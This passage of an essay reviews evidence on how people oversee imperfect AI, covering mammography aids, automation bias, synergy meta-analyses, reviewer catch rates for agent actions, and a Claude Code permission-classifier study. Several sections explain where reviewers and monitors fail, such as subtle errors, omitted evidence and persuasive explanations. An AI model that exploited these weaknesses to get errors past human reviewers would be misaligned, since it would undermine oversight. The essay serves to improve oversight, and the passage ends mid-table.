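In ordinary practice, where 10% of cancers are difficult, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 14.3% + 0.1 × 60.5% = 18.9%. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, it would be 23.5%. Converting one figure into the other requires the miss rate for each class, not just the trial's average. The conversion also assumes that readers behave the same way in both settings. Strigini and colleagues doubted this, because fewer than 1% of people who attend screening have cancer, while trials use a much higher proportion so that they can be shorter.

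If the aid's developers can cut its misses to a tenth, but for only one class of cancer, they can use the model to calculate which class would be worth more to improve. The same inputs also give the miss rates for the aid alone and the figures for a perfect aid.

| Version of the aid | Aid alone misses | Reader with the aid misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
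| Improved on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Perfect | 0% | 16.6% |

A benchmark of the aid alone would favour the improvement on easy cancers, which makes almost no difference to patients. Readers find most easy cancers whether or not the aid marks them, and their miss rate is only 4 percentage points higher when it doesn't. For difficult cancers the gap is 50 points. Strigini and colleagues call this gap an importance index. The best cases on which to improve an aid are reasonably common ones where the index is high and the aid often fails. Even with a perfect aid, readers would miss 16.6% of cancers because they sometimes dismiss ones it has marked, and only a change in the readers could lower that rate.

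They also warn against reading too much into the index, because a large gap may mean that readers depend on the aid, or only that the cancers it fails to mark are hard for everyone. To find out, researchers need to know how readers do on the same cancers without the aid. In one study covered by the medical magazine Patient Care, readers found 37.4% of the unmarked cancers without the aid and 30.1% with it, so both explanations were partly true. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) write in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* that common ways of evaluating an aid may overlook such harm.

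The model is most trustworthy for small changes. If an aid becomes much better, readers may come to rely on it more, and the probabilities used in the calculation would then no longer apply.

### False alarms

The calculations so far leave out false alarms, which can easily outnumber true warnings because most checks involve no hazard. The share of warnings that are true depends on how common hazards are, how many the AI detects, and how often it warns about harmless cases:

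share of warnings that are true = (hazard rate × detection rate) ÷ (hazard rate × detection rate + harmless rate × false alarm rate)

Suppose one check in 100 involves a hazard, and the AI detects 70% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 10% of harmless checks. In 1,000 checks there are 10 hazards, so the AI gives 7 true warnings and 99 false ones, and about 1 warning in 15 is true. If only one check in 1,000 involved a hazard, about 1 warning in 144 would be true. At the original hazard rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7% for half the warnings to be true.

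A true warning is useful only if the person hadn't already noticed the hazard. In 10,000 checks with 100 hazards, the person alone misses 20. If the person acts on every correct warning, the similar AI reduces this to 13.5 on average and the contrasting AI to 3. Each AI also gives 990 false alarms, which is about 152 for each extra hazard caught with the similar AI and 58 with the contrasting one. This ratio seems a better guide to whether a warning system is worth having than the share of its warnings that are true, which is the same for both.

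If constant false alarms led the person to ignore 15% of correct warnings instead of 5%, the team would miss 28.5% of hazards instead of 21.5%.

Overlapping errors reduce false alarms, the opposite of their effect on missed hazards. Suppose the person stops work unnecessarily on 5% of harmless checks, the AI gives a false alarm on 10%, and the laboratory stops whenever either objects. If their false alarms are independent, the laboratory stops on 14.5% of harmless checks, but if the AI's false alarms include all of the person's, it stops on only 10%. Beaumaster and Schrater give the general rule that shared errors do harm when one correct judgment is enough for success and help when every judgment has to be correct. With two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, complete overlap raises the failure rate from 4% to 20% if one correct judgment is enough, and lowers it from 36% to 20% if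 both are necessary. A single error correlation for all cases mixes these effects, so testers should calculate separate correlations for hazards and harmless cases.

### When the person checks the AI

If an AI agent acts and a person reviews its actions, the basic formula is simple:

harm rate = rate of dangerous actions × (1 − catch rate)

The agent wrote 100 dangerous procedures out of 1,000, and a chemist caught 80% of them, so together they had a harm rate of 10% × 20% = 2%. When a person reviews only some of the actions, the catch rate for the rest is zero. If some dangerous actions are much worse than others, we can calculate the harm rate for each kind, multiply it by the damage that kind does, and add up the results.

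The two parts of the formula are not independent, because the catch rate depends on what kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Suppose 80 of its 100 dangerous procedures contain obvious mistakes, of which the chemist catches 95%, and 20 contain subtle ones, of which the chemist catches 20%. The chemist misses 4 obvious mistakes and 16 subtle ones, so the overall catch rate is 80%. A new version of the agent then makes no obvious mistakes but just as many subtle ones. It produces dangerous procedures only a fifth as often, but 16 still get through. The catch rate has fallen to 20%, although the chemist is as careful as before. Anyone who applied the old catch rate to the new agent would expect only 4 dangerous procedures to get through. A catch rate therefore applies only to a particular reviewer working with a particular agent, and testers have to measure it again when the agent changes.

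Testers also need to record how many safe actions the reviewer blocks, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100% but would make the agent useless.

Small harm rates add up when an agent takes many actions to finish a task. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and gets past the reviewer, and a task takes 200 actions, about 18% of tasks will include at least one harmful action. This assumes the harmful actions are spread randomly. If they come in clusters, for instance because the agent has misunderstood the whole task, fewer tasks will go wrong, but those that do will contain several harmful actions.

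## How an imperfect AI changes the person's own error rate

A British trial of a breast-screening aid shows that a team's miss rate can be far from the rate calculated by testing the person and the AI separately. Fifty X-ray readers each judged the same 180 cases, 60 of which were cancers, once with the aid's marks and once without. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the data in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*. Readers working alone missed 24.7% of the cancers, and the aid failed to mark 25%.

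| Miss rate for readers using the aid | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Predicted by multiplying the two miss rates | 6.2% |
| Predicted by counting what reader and aid both missed separately | 14.3% |
| Observed | 24.2% |

The first prediction is too low because the readers and the aid tended to miss the same cancers. Readers working alone missed 57% of the cancers that the aid missed, but only 14% of those it marked correctly. The second prediction allows for this overlap, but it assumes that readers with the aid act on every correct mark and still find every cancer they would have found alone. Both assumptions were false. Of the readers' 724 misses with the aid, 279 were on cancers it had marked in the right place.

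In another study, Warren Burhenne and colleagues had used similar reasoning to estimate that such marks could prevent up to 77% of readers' misses. In the British trial, misses fell by about 2%, which could easily be due to chance. The conditional formula avoids this mistake, but testers can measure the miss rates used in it only while people are using the AI.

### Complacency, bias and disuse

People easily fall into automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it is usually right. If the last 200 checks found nothing wrong, the next one looks like a waste of time, especially when other work is waiting. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once and had an alarm system to help with one of them. The more often the alarms were right, the more often people obeyed them without looking at the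 evidence. Similarly, for every rise of ten percentage points in the share of the system's silences that were correct, the share people accepted without checking rose by about nine points.

On average, people checked 59% of alarms but only 35% of the cases where the AI stayed silent. These figures are rough because few of the studies recorded checking, but the pattern is worrying because every hazard the AI misses is among the silent cases. Some of this difference is sensible. If silence is right 999 times in 1,000, checking every silent case would waste time. Complacency becomes a fault when a person checks less often than the harm from a miss would justify.

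*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process control, describes a slower version of the problem. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and as automation improves, operators do the job by hand less often and lose the skill they will need in an emergency. If Bainbridge is right, a miss rate that testers measured before the AI arrived will gradually go out of date, even for cases on which the AI gives no advice.

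Automation bias means following wrong advice. A reader who calls a healthy patient back because of a false mark makes an error of commission, and one who lets a cancer pass because the aid left it unmarked makes an error of omission. Complacency leads to omissions because the reader doesn't look for what the aid missed. But an attentive reader can make the same error. Telling readers to look harder wouldn't help when they notice a faint shadow, can't decide what it is, and take the missing mark as a sign that it's harmless.

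Disuse, a term from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), means ignoring correct advice, as people may do after too many false alarms. The same person can show both disuse and automation bias on the same day. The readers in the British trial missed cancers that the aid had correctly marked, and they also seem to have been reassured by the absence of marks.

### What the 70% crossover measured

*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) tried to work out how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), which redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains the method. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly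 worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for especially large effects among several aids. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), below which an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

The number looks relevant to the dispute over LabSafety Bench, where 70% was the score that no model exceeded at identifying hazards. However, Wickens and Dixon were measuring something else:

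reliability = (correct warnings + correct silences) ÷ all cases

The benchmark score is closer to a detection rate, which doesn't count correct silences. The AI in the earlier example detects 70% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 10% of harmless checks, and one check in 100 involves a hazard. In 1,000 checks it gives 7 correct warnings and 891 correct silences, so its reliability is about 90%. An AI that never gave a warning would have a reliability of 99%, because it would be correctly silent on all 990 harmless checks.

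Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with a real system that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft will come too close. In one set of tests, its reliability reached 0.964 when cases where it correctly gave no warning were counted, but was at most 0.192 when they weren't. The gap was so large because most of the roughly 17,000 pairs of aircraft were never in conflict. Rein and colleagues also found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's detection rate alone and how much it helped people.

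The crossover is less certain than it looks. Rein and colleagues used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was significant. They estimated the crossover at 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.72. All the evidence of harm came from two studies by Dixon, Wickens and colleagues, in which people flew simulated aircraft and had an aid for a secondary task. Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossover without those two studies.

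Most of the 12 studies also used people who weren't experts at the task. Rein and colleagues suspect that experienced controllers, who already perform very well, might do worse even with an aid that is 80% or 90% reliable. That seems right, so there is no reason to expect the same crossover for every job or person. The 0.70 figure is not evidence for or against a 70% pass mark for laboratory AI.

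### How people waste good advice

People can benefit from an aid above the crossover and still miss most of the benefit it could provide. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) had people make a series of two-way judgments, either alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. Bartlett and McCarley then compared each result with the best possible performance from combining the person's own judgment with the aid's. People came close to this ideal with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the better ones. They tended to give the aid too little weight, which hardly matters when its advice is nearly worthless but loses much of the benefit when it is right 96% of the time.

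In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants judged whether an image made of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, with help from a 93%-reliable aid. Bartlett and McCarley calculated how well each person would do under seven rules for combining the person's judgment with the aid's. Participants' actual performance came closest to the two least efficient rules.

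One inefficient rule is to accept the answer when the person and the aid agree and toss a coin when they don't. The team's accuracy is then halfway between that of its members. Someone who is right 80% of the time would reach 86.5% with an aid that is right 93% of the time, and would do better by copying the aid every time. In similar experiments described in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than a person and an aid did. Better presentation isn't an easy fix, since Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, found that changing the format of the advice made no difference to how much people relied on it.

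This is compatible with Schuler's finding that people check good alarms less, provided that people trust better aids more but not by enough. The tasks also differed: the participants judging dots had one thing to do and the evidence in front of them, whereas those in Schuler's studies had a second task competing for their attention. It is plausible that busy people are more prone to complacency and people with time to spare are more prone to disuse, but a comparison across separate experiments is only weak evidence for this.

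### Breast screening when the marks are missing or wrong

In the British trial, the aid missed too few cancers for the results to show how readers respond to such failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of which were cancers. The aid had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong places on 11, and left 9 unmarked.

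Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the aid. They knew from experience that it found most cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. They recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer, compared with 76% for readers using the aid in the trial. The new cases might simply have been harder, so Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other readers judge them without the aid.

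| Cancers in the test | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The cases were hard, since even the readers without the aid did worse than usual. But readers with the aid found fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Six experienced readers later re-examined all the cancers, and their answers suggested that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those raised the share of unmarked cancers found to 33% with the aid and 54% without it, so the gap remained large.

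The main weakness is that Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with the aid recalled fewer patients of every kind, including healthy ones, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anybody. This could explain part of the difference, but it's harder to see how it would explain a gap of 25 points for unmarked cancers when the gap for correctly marked ones was 9 points and not statistically significant. A lack of qualifications is also an unlikely explanation, because the group with the aid included twice as many radiologists.

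The size of the effect is less clear. In the trial, the same people read every case with and without the aid. Of the cancers that the aid had missed, they missed 59% with it and 57% without it, a difference that could be chance. But there were only 15 such cancers, and the aid had put misplaced marks on most of those cases, so the trial reveals little about what happens when the aid marks nothing. The later experiment shows how readers can be affected by missing marks when they trust an aid that is failing unusually often. A clinic whose aid was working normally should expect less harm.

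The aid put about two marks on an average case, nearly all of them false, so a case with no marks stood out. Alberdi and colleagues also describe about a month of observing readers at work, during which some readers used a missing mark as evidence against recalling a patient. Their instructions were to use the marks only as a prompt to look, and to judge for themselves what they saw. Their inference was still reasonable, because missing marks are evidence that a patient is healthy. In the experiment, readers with the aid correctly passed 94% of unmarked healthy cases, compared with 88% without it. But the same habit also led them to miss cancers. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence that readers had been paying less attention, which makes automation bias a better explanation than complacency, although complacency is hard to rule out.

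Some readers didn't notice that the aid had got worse. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, but four of those thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. Five found its marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones, although it had correctly marked fewer of the cancers. People who check an AI can't be relied on to report that it has got worse, even when they are experts and it is missing most of what they are looking for.

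### A small average effect that hid larger ones

The trial's original analysts had found no significant effect of the aid on readers' average performance, and no sign that it affected strong and weak readers differently. Povyakalo and colleagues went back to the data with a method that could pick up opposite effects in different groups. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the aid. They measured a reader's ability, also without the aid, as

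ability = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy cases recalled

A perfect reader would score 1, and a reader who recalled patients at random would score 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues used regression to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the aid. They subtracted the estimate without the aid from the estimate with it to get the aid's effect for that combination of ability and difficulty.

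The estimates suggested a dividing line, and the raw data differed on either side of it. For the 44 weaker readers, the aid raised the share of the 45 easier cancers they recalled by 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six strongest readers, it lowered the share of the 15 hardest cancers they recalled by 14.5 points (confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). These six recalled about 40% of the hardest cancers without the aid, so they recalled roughly 26% with it.

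Across nearly 3,000 decisions about cancers, the weaker readers made about 32 more correct recalls with the aid, and the strongest made about 13 fewer. A hospital with more strong readers, or more difficult cases, could have found that the same aid did harm overall. The aid was also least useful on the hardest cancers, where readers most needed help. It correctly marked only 4 of those 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones.

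The finding about strong readers calls for some caution. Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. The evidence of harm comes from only six people and 15 cancers. Regression to the mean is also a risk, because people selected for doing unusually well in one session tend to do a little worse in another, with or without an aid. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because a reader's ability score was not significantly related to the share of cancers they found. But the relationship fell only just short of significance, so regression to the mean may well account for some of the 14.5 points. The result justifies reporting strong and weak reviewers separately in future tests, but it is too weak to predict how much a particular expert's performance will drop.

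### From marks on an X-ray to agents that argue

The aids in these studies only marked a spot, sounded an alarm or gave a one-word verdict. An AI agent can explain its answer, cite documents and respond to objections. The numbers above won't transfer to such a system, but some of the mechanisms probably will.

An omission is one of them. For example, an agent's report on a chemical procedure might discuss four risks at length and leave out a fifth. The chemist may interpret the omission the way the screening staff interpreted a missing mark, perhaps with more confidence, because a long report suggests a thorough search.

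Access to the evidence is a bigger difference. Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which people could see all the raw information available to the aid. A radiologist can look at the whole X-ray in a few seconds, whatever the aid has marked. Someone reviewing an agent may see only the records it retrieved, and checking those against the originals could take longer than doing the job again. The crossover studies don't cover cases where an AI can mislead the reviewer by leaving out evidence as well as by giving a wrong answer.

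Alberdi and colleagues report that screening staff also learned to predict which features the aid would mark, and discounted the marks they had expected on harmless features. It is harder to learn to predict an agent that gets different results when it repeats the same task, as Rabanser and colleagues found that current agents often do. The reviewer also has to start learning again whenever the developer replaces the model.

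It is less clear whether explanations make people better or worse at catching errors. Readers in the British studies badly wanted to know why the aid had marked what it did, and struggled to work it out themselves. Alberdi and colleagues considered having the aid explain its marks, but questioned whether anyone could make the explanations reliable enough to avoid causing new problems. A language model can easily produce explanations. When the model is right, its explanations could reduce disuse by giving a sceptical reviewer a reason to change their mind. When it is wrong, the reviewer may catch the error by spotting a false step in the reasoning, or may abandon a correct suspicion because of a fluent argument, when a mark alone would not have changed their mind.

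## Whether people with AI outperform either alone

People with an AI's help can be more accurate than they are alone but less accurate than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they could see an AI's prediction, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. This is augmentation, which means that the team does better than the person alone, but not synergy, which means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

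Augmentation is the right measure when a person will do the job anyway, perhaps because the law requires it. A chemist only needs to know whether the AI's warnings lead them to write fewer dangerous procedures. Synergy matters more when an organisation can give the whole job to either the person or the AI, since a team without synergy is no better than one of those options. With an agent, though, the choice is often whether to add a reviewer to work the agent will do anyway, which requires comparing the team with the agent alone. In every 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would get 270 wrong and the team 310, so people must have replaced at least 40 correct answers with wrong ones. A reviewer like that could catch a fair share of the AI's errors and still make the results worse overall.

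### The average of 106 experiments

The meta-analysis that Radpour cites, by Vaccaro and colleagues, combines 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The papers contain 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. There are more effect sizes than experiments because many experiments included more than one version of the AI or more than one measure of performance.

Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower.

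| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

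In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Someone who reviews an agent's work usually has to approve or reject it, even if the agent has created something, so the result for decision tasks seems more relevant to oversight.

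Whether the person or the AI was better alone made an even bigger difference. The researchers who ran the hotel experiment also had people identify birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

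The formula for joint failure can be used to estimate how much each team could have gained. If their errors were independent, the person and the AI would both be wrong on about 12% of the hotel reviews (45% × 27%) and 5% of the birds (19% × 27%). A team that was right whenever either member was right would then score 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The bird team gained 9 of the 14 points available above its better member's score, while the hotel team scored 4 points below its better member. The people judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance on a yes-or-no question, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

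In more than 95% of these teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. As agents become better than people at more tasks, the pattern suggests that reviewers will more often lower average accuracy, but that alone isn't a good reason to remove the reviewers. Suppose a refund agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, five of them very expensive, and a clerk's review raises the total to 60 but stops four of the expensive ones. The shop is probably better off with the clerk. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about rare but very serious errors. However, many of the experiments recorded only overall accuracy, so the averages can't show how often people prevent such errors.

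### What the participants knew

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn to tell when the AI was right. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was correct. Berger and colleagues cite "74 studies" rather than the original's 106 experiments because they count papers, but they use the same 370 effect sizes.

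Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. Synergy was −0.17 without feedback (95% credible interval −0.37 to 0.00) and 0.12 with it (−0.28 to 0.34), so neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Perhaps feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. But none of the studies varied feedback alone, so the better results with feedback may have another cause, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational.

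Another reason for caution is that one paper from 2021 supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback. Its participants received an AI's advice while judging whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) re-analysed the data from the 2021 paper's 1,621 participants. On average, the teams beat both people alone and the AI alone, but they did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The gains came almost entirely from people accepting the AI's answer when it was right. So a team can outperform both people and the AI on average even though the AI makes people worse at the cases where a reviewer is supposed to help.

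In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object that researchers often blame participants for mistakes that a perfectly rational person could also have made. In a simplified version of one of their examples, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays and is right 80% of the time. Nobody tells them what share of flights are late. Assuming the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, 80% of its warnings are correct if half of all flights are late, but only about 17% are correct if 5% of flights are late. Participants therefore can't tell whether ignoring a warning is sensible or a mistake.

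Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies from 2018 to 2021, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition. This undermines claims that people are biased or rely too much on AI. It affects the averages in the meta-analysis less because, as Hullman and colleagues acknowledge, a randomised experiment can still show that an AI raised or lowered accuracy.

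People who review agents often don't know the agent's error rate either, so an experiment that withholds it may give a fair idea of how they will perform. But it won't show whether the remedy is to train the reviewers or simply to tell them the error rate. The experiments also differ from agent work in a more basic way. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings in which people had only one task, and that only two involved a system that carried out its own solution unless the person vetoed it.

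### Results with generative AI

Generative AI doesn't seem to have stopped teams of people and AI from doing worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23, which gave some reason to hope that newer AI would do better. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the shortfall again in *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to search for and analyse experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 version has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of person or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals for the two meta-analyses overlap, so this isn't evidence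 that teams have got worse.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The other 397 can't show whether the person improved on what the AI could do alone, which matters when deciding whether an agent needs a reviewer. The automated method could also have introduced mistakes, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Teams did better, on both augmentation and synergy, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This too is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

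Conversation may work better than one-off advice. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself.

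This is good evidence that synergy is possible. However, both models are old, and a current model might answer so many of these questions correctly that a person could add little. People also changed a right answer to a wrong one on an estimated 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama. These losses were smaller than the gains, but a reviewer who drops a correct objection to an agent's plan could do serious harm.

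Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, argue that synergy can arise when the person and the AI have different information or are good at different things. In one of their experiments, people estimated house prices with help from an AI. Both had a table of data, but only the people could see a photograph of the house. The teams did better than either the people or the AI could alone. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary of a refund request has no such extra information. Calling the customer would probably help the clerk more than rereading the summary.

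### Why the most accurate AI may not make the best team

The best singles player in tennis isn't necessarily the best doubles partner, and Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that the same is true of AI. In their model, the AI gives an answer and states its confidence, and the user either accepts the answer or solves the case without it. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *β* points, and solving a case costs *λ* points of effort. If the user's own answers are right with probability *a*, accepting is worthwhile when

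confidence × (1 + *β*) − *β* ≥ *a* × (1 + *β*) − *β* − *λ*

which simplifies to

confidence ≥ *a* − *λ* ÷ (1 + *β*)

For a user who is always right, with an effort cost of 0.5 and an error cost of 1, the cutoff is 75%. The user ignores every answer below it, so the AI's accuracy on those cases makes no difference to the team. In an invented example, a clerk who is always right can handle 1,000 refund requests with either of two agents:

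| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 87% | 83% |
| Answers the clerk accepts | 500, all correct | 700, of which 680 correct |
| Requests the clerk solves | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions by the team | 0 | 20 |
| Team's points if an error costs 1 | 750 | 810 |
| Team's points if an error costs 10 | 750 | 630 |

Agent B is less accurate than agent A, but it makes the better team when the penalty for an error is below 4 points, because it saves the clerk the work of handling 200 requests. Above 4 points, agent A makes the better team. The best teammate by this measure is therefore not always the safest, and a developer who sets the penalty too low could choose the more dangerous team.

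Bansal and colleagues trained AI models to maximize the team's expected points, using two artificial datasets and four real ones on subjects such as credit and hospital deaths. On one artificial dataset, a model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the points the team actually earned rose from 0.59 to 0.65 per case. But on all four real datasets, the points earned fell. Expected points mostly rose, but they were calculated using the model's own confidence. The users were also simulated, always right when they solved a case themselves, and perfectly rational about when to do so. The results show that the most accurate AI doesn't always make the best team, but they give developers little reason to sacrifice accuracy in practice. The approach also requires the AI's confidence to be trustworthy, which Rabanser and colleagues' results on GAIA give some reason to doubt.

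### A trial of a whole screening workflow

Most of these experiments end when the team gives its answer, but the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) followed women for two years after breast screening to see who turned out to have cancer. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, software in the trial's AI group gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and also marked suspicious areas.

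*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

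| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was not more than 20% higher than without it. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI workflow met that standard. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline overstates the result, because the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be chance.

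Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer appearing afterwards. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught in time, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

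Even so, MASAI is much stronger evidence about safety in use than the earlier mammography studies, in which readers judged test sets with an unusually high share of cancers. If radiologists became complacent or ignored good marks, the results already include the effect. But the trial had no group where the AI worked alone or where one radiologist worked without it, so it measured neither synergy nor augmentation in the strict sense. Instead, it tested whether a clinic can replace its current workflow with this one without missing many more cancers. The results don't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks, or whether a different AI would do as well. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a new study that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

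At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial is no guide to agents whose actions take effect before anyone has seen them. Many agents also do work that is closer to open-ended diagnosis than to looking for a tumour on an X-ray, and the results for open-ended diagnosis are less encouraging. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

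## How often people catch the mistakes of AI agents

In the few experiments that have measured this, people checking an AI agent stopped between one in seven and three in five of its mistakes. The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment, which Anthropic commissioned to test Claude Code, its coding agent.

Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user approves or rejects the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that new sessions for most individual and team subscribers now start in auto mode, where a classifier makes this decision instead. The classifier is a separate AI model that judges whether an action is dangerous. Anthropic defended the change partly by comparing the classifier with people.

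### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded fault, an error planted to test whether the reviewer notices it. Approving the command had no effect on the computer.

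The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it would still have let 11% through.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The number of commands that both blocked, and the number that both allowed, can be found by subtraction.

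| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
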